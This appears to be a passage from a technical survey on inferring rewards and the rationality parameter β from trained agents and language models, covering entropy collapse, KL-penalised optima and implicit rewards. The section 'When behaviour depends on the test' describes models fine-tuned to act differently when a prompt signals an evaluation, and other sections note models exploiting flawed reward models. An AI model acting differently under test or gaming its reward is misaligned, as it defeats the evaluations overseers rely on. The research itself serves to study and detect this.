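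Li and colleagues argue instead that clipping helps by removing tokens with high advantages or high confidence, so that entropy changes less in either direction. This explanation fits Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks the updates of some high-covariance tokens. It fits DAPO poorly, because DAPO widens the clipping range and so clips fewer tokens. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from using the word "clipping" for rules that remove different updates.

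The disagreement about reusing a batch for several updates is more substantial. Petrenko and colleagues say reuse amplifies entropy collapse and that a strictly on-policy method keeps more entropy in most settings, while Xu and colleagues saw almost no difference. The starting model may explain the conflicting results. Petrenko and colleagues expect on-policy training to lose entropy too if the model's confidence already matches the reward well, and Xu and colleagues started from a model specialised in mathematics. The learning rate may also matter. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues gave strictly on-policy methods a rate 2.83 times as high. If they did the same in this comparison, the larger steps would have partly made up for taking fewer of them.

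### How far this carries over to games and control

All these measurements come from language models, so entropy may fall at a different rate in a PPO agent that plays Atari or controls a robot. The covariance formula applies to any policy with a softmax over separate scores. Similarly, the entropy of a Gaussian policy with continuous actions falls if actions near the mean, where the density is highest, have higher advantages than actions far from it.

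Entropy probably falls on a different schedule in an agent that learns a game from scratch than in a pretrained language model, because the agent's policy starts close to uniform. Its log-probabilities are nearly equal, so their covariance with the advantage is close to zero and entropy hardly changes at first. With two actions and steady natural-gradient updates, entropy falls fastest when the better action's probability reaches about 0.82. The agent should therefore lose entropy slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, whereas a pretrained language model can lose it quickly from the first step. Many game-playing agents are also trained with an entropy bonus, which counteracts the loss of entropy as the policy becomes more certain.

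The results on clipping in language models carry over less well to game-playing agents. When Park and colleagues trained a language model with freshly initialised weights on random rewards, its entropy stayed roughly constant because its policy was nearly uniform. A game-playing agent with four equally likely actions is similar, since each action's probability can move from 0.25 to 0.2 or 0.3 before it reaches a clipping bound. Asymmetric clipping may therefore have little effect on such an agent early in training. The pattern seen in language models is more plausible later, in states where one action has become dominant.

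### Confidence without a good reason

Experiments with random rewards show that β can be a misleading measure of rationality. Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered the entropy of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Someone estimating β for one of these models during training would see it rise, even though the reward never favoured one answer over another.

With a real reward, a policy can also collapse onto the wrong action. Suppose the three-arm policy ends up choosing the second-best arm with probability 0.99 and each of the others with probability 0.005. An observer who assumes β = 10 will conclude that the second-best arm is worth 0.53 more than the best one, when it is worth 0.1 less. Assuming a higher β shrinks the error, but the observer will still rank the second-best arm above the best one.

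Sampling can make such a mistake persist. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, a group of eight samples contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the more severely entropy collapses, the less well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

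Collapse also makes it hard to observe how the agent ranks the actions it rejects. If two rejected actions have probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001, an observer would need to see about three rejected actions to identify the likelier one with 95% confidence, which would take about 3,000 visits to the state. An observer with access to the exact probabilities could read the order directly, but it may have little to do with the actions' values, because ordinary policy-gradient updates barely correct the probabilities of rare actions. If the agent stops sampling both actions, their order depends largely on the starting policy and on side effects of updates elsewhere in the network.

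### Uneven collapse

Entropy doesn't fall equally in all states. During Park and colleagues' training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of visited states with a dominant token changed as follows:

| Training steps | Top token at least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

After 360 steps, the policy was nearly deterministic in most states, but in 3% of states the top token still had a probability below 0.7. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that entropy is consistently higher at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". Cui and colleagues measured a higher covariance on easy prompts than on hard ones, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that entropy fell faster on prompts similar to the training data.

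These differences alone don't rule out a single β, because none of these measurements account for the action gaps. But the way policies learn is a good reason to expect β to vary.

Consider two states that each have two actions with a gap of 1. The agent starts at 50/50 in both, learns by the ordinary policy gradient, and visits the first state ten times as often as the second. An update's average effect on a state is proportional to how often the agent visits it, so the first state gets ten times as much training. If the total (step size times number of updates) is 100 in the first state and 10 in the second, then:

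| | Common state | Rare state |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the better action | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| β fitted to this state | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Error rate under a pooled β of 4.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Action gap inferred with the pooled β | 1.15 | 0.59 |

The pooled β is closer to the common state's value because that state supplies ten times as much data. An observer who uses the pooled β will conclude that the agent cares roughly half as much about the choice in the rare state as about the choice in the common one, although the two choices matter equally.

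GRPO adds another source of variation because it divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a prompt that the model gets right half the time and 0.22 for one that it gets right 95% of the time. The advantage gap between a correct and a wrong answer is therefore 2 on the first prompt and 4.6 on the second, so the model gets a stronger push towards the correct answer on the prompt it already gets right more often.

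## Language models trained with a KL penalty

Developers often train a language model by scoring its answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to its reference policy, the model it started as. As in the Boltzmann model, the best policy under this objective is exponential in the reward, but each answer's exponential term is multiplied by its probability under the reference policy. An observer who infers rewards from the trained policy and ignores the reference policy can therefore be wrong about which of two answers has the higher reward.

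### The optimum

For each prompt x, training looks for the policy over whole answers y that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Se-DPO* (2026) and most other papers write the KL coefficient as β, which here stands for the observer's inverse temperature. The solution comes from the same algebra that Richemond and Maginnis used for the soft-optimal policy. For any distribution p over answers,

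E_p[r] − λ KL(p ‖ π_ref) = λ log Z(x) − λ KL(p ‖ π*)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. As in their proof, π* is the unique optimum. Its log-odds between two answers are

log(π*(b)/π*(a)) = log(π_ref(b)/π_ref(a)) + (r(b) − r(a))/λ

This is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/λ and a non-uniform prior. If the reference policy gave every answer the same probability, the first term would vanish, leaving an ordinary softmax. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

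### Two answers

Suppose the reference policy gives answer a with probability 0.9 and answer b with probability 0.1. The reward for b is 1 higher than for a, and λ = 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of b by e² = 7.39, so the trained model gives b with probability 0.739 / (0.9 + 0.739) = 0.45.

An observer who assumes a plain softmax with β = 2 sees that a is still the more common answer and infers that it is better by 0.10. The log-ratio to the reference policy is log(0.45/0.1) = 1.51 for b and log(0.55/0.9) = −0.49 for a. Multiplying the difference of 2.0 by λ correctly shows that b is better by 1.

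The plain reading is off by λ log 9, so a weaker penalty makes it more accurate:

| λ | Probability of b after training | Value of b over a, plain softmax | Value of b over a, log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | −1.20 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.78 | 1 |

The error can be much larger for real answers, which contain hundreds of tokens. If one answer is 100 tokens longer than another and the extra tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, the longer answer's reference term is lower by 50. At λ = 0.1, a plain softmax would make the longer answer look worse by 5 units of reward.

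The plain softmax still predicts the model's answers exactly, because the model is soft-optimal for the combined reward r + λ log π_ref. It fails only if the observer wants to recover r, the reward that training added. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models, sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer when the reference model is unavailable. This is equivalent to assuming the plain softmax, so the resulting scores mix the training reward with the reference model's log-probabilities.

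### Whether training reaches the optimum

A training run that stops early can keep the right form with the wrong scale. With exact natural-gradient updates in small steps, the difference between the log-ratios of b and a is

(r(b) − r(a)) × (1 − exp(−ληT)) / λ

after T updates of size η. In the two-answer example with ηT = 4, the observer would infer a gap of 0.86 instead of 1. The same shrinkage applies to every pair of answers, so their ranking is right.

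The ordinary policy gradient shrinks some implied reward gaps more than others because it learns slowly about rare answers. Suppose two prompts each have two answers with a reward gap of 1, and let λ = 0.5 and ηT = 4 again. If the reference policy is split 50/50 on the first prompt and 90/10 against the better answer on the second, the log-ratios imply gaps of 0.58 and 0.38 respectively. An observer would wrongly conclude that the reward gap is larger for the first prompt.

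Many training runs for mathematical reasoning, including those of Cui and colleagues, omit the KL penalty. The optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and long training can end in entropy collapse. A short run may still resemble a KL-penalised one because, as with bandits, natural-gradient training gives a policy proportional to π_ref exp(ηT r), with ηT replacing 1/λ.

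For tasks with a right answer, a model can be checked against the KL-penalised optimum without knowing λ. If every correct solution receives a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of all correct solutions to a prompt by the same factor, so their log-ratios should be equal. A large spread among these log-ratios would show that the model is not at the optimum for that reward.

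Even when a run has a KL penalty, the penalty's weight λ may change during training. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO and a controller that raises λ when the KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below. Doubling the reward can then double λ and leave the policy unchanged, as with a SAC agent whose α adjusts automatically. The KL divergence levelled off in all their runs except that of the smallest model, Pythia-70M. A policy near its optimum would show this plateau, but the controller could also produce it.

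Reward models also make mistakes, which training exploits. If a reward model overrates an answer by 1, the error multiplies that answer's probability relative to the others by e^(1/λ) in the optimal policy, which is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a flawed reward model's scores with a separate "gold" reward that stands for true quality. Plain PPO reached a gold reward of 3.52, and its flawed score was 1.86 higher. A KL penalty of 0.02 reduced the exploitation but did not end it, giving a gold reward of 3.78 and a difference of 1.42.

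Exploitation is consistent with the formula, since a perfectly trained model would also exploit its reward model. But it means even exact log-ratios describe the reward model's scores rather than the human preferences it was trained to predict.

### Rewards read from log-ratios

Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when an observer compares two answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this equation to fit the language model to human comparisons, treating λ times the log-ratio as the reward. Researchers call this quantity an implicit reward.

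*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the equation defines an implicit reward for any policy. This is trivial in the same way that every policy is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. Even two unrelated models have log-ratios between their probabilities, so log-ratios are evidence of a training objective only if they also predict something else, such as which of two new answers the training reward favours.

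Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, with the same data and loss. In each pair, the explicit model adds a linear layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the answer, and the implicit model uses the log-ratio as its score.

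In the simplest experiment, explicit and implicit models learned to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing and means they ranked most of the paraphrases backwards.

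Razin and colleagues trace this to the way an update that raises the probability of one word in a language model lowers the probability of others that could appear in the same place, including its synonyms. For an extreme case, with one-token answers and a network whose internal representations stay fixed, they prove that training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from the training data, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%.

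The results on ordinary datasets are more mixed. The table gives average accuracy over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
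| Mathematics | Other mathematics answers | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Log-ratios are therefore unreliable mainly when the wording changes. On a new subject, they can do better than an explicit model.

These models learned from fixed pairs of answers, so the results may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy that samples its own answers will try some paraphrases and receive a reward for each. At the exact optimum, two paraphrases with equal rewards have equal log-ratios. The experiments do not show how close reinforcement learning comes to this.

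Another of their results supports using log-ratios. A model trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start) ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, yet it never produced a valid route. A tiny probability raised by a fixed factor is still tiny, so an observer who only sampled answers from this model would have found no sign of the preference.

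Later papers mostly accept the finding. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) repeats that token-level implicit rewards fit the training data but often generalise poorly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO model's implicit reward averaged 55.4, compared with 61.9 and 70.0 for two explicit reward models. This is weaker evidence than Razin and colleagues' comparison because the three models started from different language models.

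Scores for single tokens are harder to interpret than scores for whole answers. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows that an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If the reward arrives only at the end, λ times a token's log-ratio at the optimum is the change in soft value that the token causes. A token can therefore score highly by improving the answer's prospects, without earning any reward itself. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) warns that a model fitted to the correctness of whole answers may give misleading scores for partial ones. Token scores also shift during training. *Se-DPO* reports that the top fifth of tokens by implicit reward at earlier checkpoints has limited overlap with the top fifth at the final checkpoint.

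### Inferring the objective from samples

An observer can recover the reward without any probabilities by comparing answers from the trained model with answers from the reference model. Draw one answer from each and shuffle them. If the trained model is at the optimum, the probability that y₁ is the trained model's answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ))

The reference probabilities cancel because both are factors in the probability of each possible assignment of the two answers to the two models. In the two-answer example, the trained model gives b and the reference model gives a in 0.45 × 0.9 = 41% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 5.5%. When the answers differ, b therefore comes from the trained model 88% of the time. The log-odds are 2, and multiplying them by λ again gives a reward gap of 1.

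Two recent attempts to infer a language model's learned objective use this likelihood. Bou and colleagues present theirs as a Bradley–Terry model (a softmax over two options) in which the trained model noisily prefers its own answer to the original model's. Their formula is the same, with a fixed temperature parameter in place of 1/λ. Beigi and colleagues start from the KL-penalised optimum and prove that the cancellation also holds when one trained answer is compared with several reference answers.

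| | Bou and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Noise model | Softmax over two answers | Softmax over five answers, one of them from the trained model |
| Form of the reward | Linear in fixed text features, with a posterior over the weights | Neural network with 98 million parameters |
| Language models | Seven, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Mainly Llama-2-7B |
| Known training reward | A toxicity classifier, or a helpfulness reward model | Five published reward models |
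| Main result | Picks the trained model's answer in 75–77% of toxicity pairs and 73% of helpfulness pairs (Llama models) | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward |

Both teams knew the true reward, so their results can be checked against it. Beigi and colleagues' correlations are also a rough test of the KL-penalised formula. With enough data, their network learns the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, whether or not the trained model is at its optimum. Under the formula, this log-ratio should rise linearly with the true reward. The linear correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91, which means a straight line accounts for about 74% to 83% of the variation. The rest could come from the network's errors, incomplete training or differences between prompts.

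The correlations don't measure the slope. Beigi and colleagues' derivation drops λ partway through, so they recover the reward divided by λ, which preserves the ranking of answers but not the size of the differences. The method also needs a lot of data. For one reward model, the rank correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers and 0.89 with 50,000.

They then trained a new model on the recovered reward. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers to those of the original trained model in 48% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the untrained starting model. These win rates are more informative than the KL divergences from the original trained model, which were small for both the new model (0.024) and the starting model (0.046). If the divergences covered whole answers, a value of 0.046 could not lower the win rate below about 35%. The starting model's win rate was 18%, so the divergences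 are probably averages per token.

Bou and colleagues' accuracy of about 75% is hard to judge on its own. The trained and original models often give similar answers to the same prompt, so even the true reward would sometimes pick the wrong one. Calibration would be a better test of the noise model, but the published figures are inconsistent. Each wrong pick has a squared error of at least 0.25 in its predicted probability. With 24.8% of picks wrong, the Brier score, which is the average squared error, must be at least 0.062, but the paper gives 0.053 for Llama-3.2-1B. Rescaling the probabilities before scoring them might explain this, but then the good calibration describes the rescaled probabilities rather than the original ones.

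A narrower posterior is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. The logarithm of the posterior's volume fell to −897, compared with −196 for a single round, though accuracy hardly changed. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are used all at once or in five parts, so the difference must come from their approximation, the amount of optimisation or the amount of data. A posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward if the noise model is wrong.

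Their strongest evidence comes from retraining. The reward inferred after one round ranked answers fairly well, but PPO training on it produced broken fragments that avoided toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true classifier did and kept the text fluent. An inferred reward can therefore rank existing answers fairly well and still fail when a new policy is trained on it.

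The likelihood applies only approximately because Bou and colleagues used top-p and top-k sampling, which discard unlikely tokens at each step. The answers therefore don't follow the models' full distributions, and the reference probabilities no longer cancel exactly.

### When behaviour depends on the test

All these methods treat the trained model as one fixed policy. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, objects that a model may act differently when something in the prompt indicates an evaluation. He writes the policy as π(a|h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is a signal correlated with being tested. Two models can then behave identically on every test but pursue different goals elsewhere, and no analysis of the test results can distinguish them.

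In Santos-Grueiro's illustration, two agents cross a grid with deadly lava. One always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut wherever guardrails are sparse. Every test layout has guardrails, so the agents' test records are identical, but only half the layouts in later use have them. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt openly signals an evaluation, and the model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does.

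Pooling responses to test prompts with responses to other prompts can lead an observer to infer a reward that fits neither. Suppose the model from the two-answer example gives b with probability 0.45 during tests and 0.1, the same as the reference model, at other times. An observer who pools equal numbers of test and non-test responses sees b 28% of the time and infers a reward gap of 0.61. Computed separately, the log-ratios imply a gap of 1 during tests and 0 at other times.

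The theorem assumes that the two models match on all tested histories and differ on others, so its conclusion follows almost directly from tests being finite. The conclusion would also hold for a model that reacts to no signal. Santos-Grueiro accepts that inverse reinforcement learning can work when behaviour doesn't depend on the evaluation.

A second result in the paper is more useful to an observer because it limits how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the two are equally likely, the probability of any response can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information in nats that the signal carries about which one is happening. A signal that carries 0.02 nats allows a difference of at most 0.2. A signal that always reveals which one is happening carries 0.69 nats, which allows any difference. Observers can therefore reduce the problem by making test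 prompts resemble ordinary use. They can also include the signal in the state and fit the reward separately with and without it, but this works only for signals they have thought of.

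## Estimating the rationality temperature

A softmax noise model needs a value for the inverse temperature β. Behaviour alone does not determine β, because an agent's choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. Once the scale of the reward is fixed, β is easy to estimate. For a trained agent, the meaning of the estimate depends on why the agent's choices vary.

### Why behaviour doesn't determine β

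In the Boltzmann-rational model, doubling every reward and halving β leaves βQ*, and therefore the policy, unchanged. The delivery robot turns right with probability 0.69 whether the dock is worth 1, the parcel is worth 2 and β = 1, or the dock is worth 2, the parcel is worth 4 and β = 0.5. In the soft-optimal model, doubling both the reward and α also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it doubles the agent's whole objective.

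More data doesn't help separate β from the scale of the reward, and neither do more environments if β stays constant, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other in every environment. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes the same point about agents that compete with each other, and adds that assuming the wrong temperature gives the recovered rewards the wrong scale.

If β is given, the freedom disappears. Skalse and Abate show that a Boltzmann-rational policy then determines the reward except for two kinds of change, neither of which affects the action gaps. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for any function Φ of the state. The other change moves reward between possible next states without changing its average.

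### Ways to fix the scale

The most direct way to estimate β is to watch the agent pursue a reward the observer already knows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that estimating β requires such a calibration reward, and that leaving β out, as is common, amounts to setting it to 1.

Another way is to normalise the reward, but then β depends on the convention. These four descriptions of the delivery robot give identical behaviour:

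| Convention | Dock | Parcel | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared rewards sum to 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| Rewards sum to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3 |

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies the decisions of language models, fixes the two endpoints. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared rewards, and *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses the plain sum. Values of β are therefore not comparable between papers with different conventions.

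For an artificial agent, the observer may also know the coefficient used in training. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) recovers a reward from a policy π that training kept close to a prior policy p:

r(s, a) = α log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, so α sets the scale of the action gaps. The observer needs the effective coefficient, which can differ from the one set in the code, for example when a PPO implementation rescales the advantages.

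### Maximum likelihood under a known reward

Take a single state in which the agent picks action a with probability p(a). The average log-likelihood under a softmax is

L(β) = β Σ_a p(a) Q(a) − log Σ_a exp(β Q(a))

The slope of L is the average Q-value of the agent's choices minus the average Q-value of the model's choices. Its second derivative is minus the variance of the Q-values under the model. A variance can't be negative, so L is concave, and any local maximum is also a global maximum.

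The soft-optimal model is harder because the soft Q-values themselves depend on β. Let W(s) = β V_soft(s), and suppose the task ends after a fixed number of steps without discounting. The model's log-probability of an action is β Q_soft(s, a) − W(s), and β Q_soft(s, a) is β times the expected reward plus the average of W in the next state. Adding these terms along the agent's path and averaging cancels every intermediate W:

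L(β) = β × (agent's expected return) − W(s₀)

W(s₀) is the highest value of β × return + entropy that any policy achieves. For each policy this quantity is a straight line in β, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. L is a straight line minus a convex function, so it is concave. The slope of W(s₀) is the return of the policy that achieves the maximum, which is the soft-optimal policy, and therefore

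dL/dβ = agent's expected return − model's expected return

MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm uses this gradient. It computes the soft-optimal policy for the current β, subtracts that policy's expected return from the agent's, moves β by a step proportional to the difference, and repeats. In a random environment, the cancellation holds on average but not for every short record. The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't have this problem. Its Q* doesn't depend on β, so the one-state formula applies in each visited state and the sum is concave for any record.

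Consider one state with three actions worth 3, 2 and 0, and an agent that picks them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Its choices are worth 2.5 on average. Starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the algorithm gives:

| Step | β | Model's average value | Agent's average minus model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 2.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 2.52 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 2.51 | −0.01 |

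The estimate of β converges to 0.75. At this value, the model assigns the three actions probabilities of 63%, 30% and 7%, which match the average value of the agent's choices but not how often it takes each action. The algorithm finds the best β even when no β fits well.

### How much data the estimate needs

If the softmax model is correct, the standard error of β after n choices is about 1/√(n × variance of the Q-values under the model). When all the actions are equally good, the variance is zero and the choices carry no information about β. The variance also approaches zero when the agent almost never errs.

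With two actions, the relative error in the estimate of β is smallest when the action gap is about 2.4/β, where the agent picks the better action 92% of the time. After a hundred such choices, the standard error is about 15% of β. If the gap is 0.1/β or 10/β, the standard error after a hundred choices is larger than β itself. An experimenter who can choose the test states should therefore look for ones where the agent picks the worse action about one time in twelve.

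Ghosal and colleagues compared estimated and true values of β for simulated demonstrators, which were soft-optimal agents on 10 × 10 grids with four colours of tile. Each reward assigned a value to each colour. They fitted β to five demonstrations for each of four known rewards. The mean error was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 when the demonstrator compared two paths instead, and 0.048 when it chose when to stop a moving robot. The table of errors has no indication of whether they are absolute or relative. An absolute error of 0.05 would be small for a β of 1 but large for a β of 0.1.

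These demonstrators followed the softmax by construction, so the experiment tests the estimator and not the noise model. A second experiment is more relevant to trained agents because its demonstrators had systematic biases. Some were myopic, with too low a discount factor, and others were optimistic, overestimating the probability of good outcomes. Ghosal and colleagues used each demonstrator's exact policy to find the β with the smallest KL divergence from it, which removes sampling error. The fitted β hardly varied between rewards for myopic demonstrators but varied much more for optimistic ones, so a β calibrated on one reward was a poor guide to an optimistic demonstrator's behaviour under another. The same could be true of an agent whose mistakes come from unfinished training.

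Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to using trained agents. They trained networks with QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, on a simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task, then sampled actions from a softmax over the learned Q-values, with β = 3 for the lander and β = 5 for driving. But they chose β themselves, so the randomness did not come from training. They also gave their inference method the true β and left estimating it to future work. A direct test would train soft Q-learning agents with several values of α and check whether the fitted β is 1/α each time, but none of these experiments did this.

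### Why the estimate diverges for deterministic agents

For a greedy agent that makes no mistakes, the gradient is positive at every finite β, so the estimate rises without limit.

When an agent is always right, the estimate of β keeps rising, but slowly enough to look as if it has converged. With an action gap of 1, the average gradient of the log-likelihood is 1/(1 + e^β), so with a step size of 1, β is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2018) notes that choices in typical experiments change little once β passes 10. Capping β at 10 may therefore have little effect on the predicted choices, but it gives every deterministic agent an estimate of exactly 10.

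The problem is harder to notice with a prior because the estimate no longer sits at a boundary. Suppose the observer uses an exponential prior on β with mean 1 and sees n correct choices at a gap of 1. The most probable β is log(n − 1), or 4.6 after 100 choices and 9.2 after 10,000. Without a prior, an agent that made exactly one mistake in 100 choices would also get an estimate of 4.6, so the prior has the same effect as counting one of the correct choices as a mistake. If the estimate keeps rising as the observer loosens the prior or doubles the data, the data give only a lower bound on β.

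### Fixing β, fitting it or letting it vary

Observers can treat β in several ways, which differ in what they need and in what the data leave open:

| Treatment of β | What the observer must supply | What the data can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by hand | A value for β | The true scale of the reward |
| One fitted value | A known reward, or a normalisation and varied choices | The scale, if it rests on a normalisation |
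| Prior over β | A prior for β as well as for the reward | The scale, however long the record |
| A different β in each state | The reward, or strong limits on how β and the reward vary | Whether a state has a high β or a large action gap |
| β that changes over training | Dated behaviour and a schedule with few parameters | The scale, unless the reward is known |

Bajgar and colleagues say that most current methods for Bayesian IRL require the designer to fix β. Fixing it is acceptable if the conclusion doesn't depend on the reward's scale. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used β = 1 and repeated its analysis with several other settings of β. The learned values changed in scale, but the gap between the agents' beliefs and actions still shrank after the agents reasoned. The choice of β matters more with a finite record and a prior on the reward, because the prior stops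 the reward from rescaling freely to compensate for a wrong β.

Fitting a single β avoids choosing its value arbitrarily but assumes that all the data share that value. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead gives the demonstrator separate rationality parameters before and after the robot asks about neglected features, with the same reward for both. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a method that uses several demonstrators and fixes β for each in advance, based on that demonstrator's stated level of suboptimality.

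Integrating over a prior on β makes the observer more cautious. If the delivery robot turns right ten times, an observer who fixes β at 1 gets odds of about 12,000 to 1 for reward A over reward B, in which the parcel is worthless. With β fixed at 5, the odds exceed 10²¹ to 1. If the observer considers β = 0, 1 and 5 equally likely, the odds are only about 880 to 1, because a robot with reward B and β = 0 could have turned right ten times by chance. But a prior doesn't remove the confounding between β and the action gap. If the observer doesn't know the size of the gap, they can learn only that β times the gap is, say, 0.8, even from unlimited data. The priors then determine how the posterior spreads over the possible pairs of β and gap.

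Fitting a separate β for each state adds a confound between β and reward within an environment. Log-odds of 2 in one state and 1 in another could mean that the reward difference between the options is twice as large in the first state, or that β is twice as large there. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* gives each path a probability proportional to exp(Σ β(s) R(s)), where R is minus the cost. Swapping β and R leaves these probabilities unchanged, so one agent's behavior can't distinguish them. The paper addresses this by observing several agents that share a reward but differ in β.

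A shared reward alone isn't enough to separate β from R, because multiplying R in one state by a positive constant and dividing every agent's β there by the same constant leaves their product unchanged. It can be enough in the paper's model because β and R are both linear functions of the same few features, so R is the linear factor that all the agents have in common. The evidence is one small gridworld example, in which the true parameters were recovered from a discrete set of candidates. The paper also describes larger experiments, but they were not run.

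For an agent that is still learning, *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) suggests modelling the temperature as a cooling schedule with one unknown parameter. This approach needs little data but fails if β sometimes falls, as it can when a SAC agent tunes α. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) avoids β by inferring the reward that explains each change from one policy to the next, which requires behaviour from each policy in a sequence. The reward's scale still cannot be separated from the step size, since doubling the reward and halving the step size produces the same ordinary policy-gradient update.

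### What a fitted β means for a trained agent

If the agent is soft-optimal, β is 1/α, which the designer chose or an algorithm tuned. It reflects the weight of entropy relative to reward in the training objective, and *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) likewise notes that only this ratio determines how much the agent explores. When the observer knows the training reward, agreement between the fitted β and 1/α is good evidence for the model, because the fit did not use α.

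If the training objective has no entropy term, β may measure how far training has progressed, as it does for an agent trained on a bandit problem by the natural policy gradient. This agent's β would keep rising with more training, so it isn't a stable property of the agent.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes β as the amount of effort that an initially indifferent agent can put into finding out which actions are good. This interpretation suits a person, who can think longer about a hard choice, better than a policy network that does the same amount of computation before every action.

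A fitted β can also result entirely from variables the observer left out. Suppose the delivery robot always turns right on dry days and left on wet ones, and one day in five is wet. An observer who doesn't record the weather sees it turn right 80% of the time and, with an action gap of 0.8, estimates β = 1.7. If the observer added the weather to the state and the reward, the randomness would disappear and the estimate would diverge. The single β fitted to an epsilon-greedy agent also comes from a model that doesn't fit the agent's behavior. An unrestricted reward, such as the log π that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses, can absorb all the randomness, and β then carries no information.

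An experimenter who controls training can find out which explanation applies by changing one thing at a time. If β comes from the training coefficient α, halving α and retraining to convergence should double β. If β reflects training progress, training longer with the same α should raise it. If β changes when the observer adds features to the fitted reward for the same agent, at least part of the apparent randomness came from the reward class.

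## Using the exact action probabilities of a queried policy

An observer with access to a trained network can give it any state and read π(a|s) for every action, including actions it would almost never take, whereas an observer of a person sees only the actions the person takes. Reading the probabilities directly removes sampling error and lets the observer write down every reward under which the policy is soft-optimal. The probabilities don't determine which of those rewards is the right one, and in states the agent rarely visited, they may have little to do with any reward.

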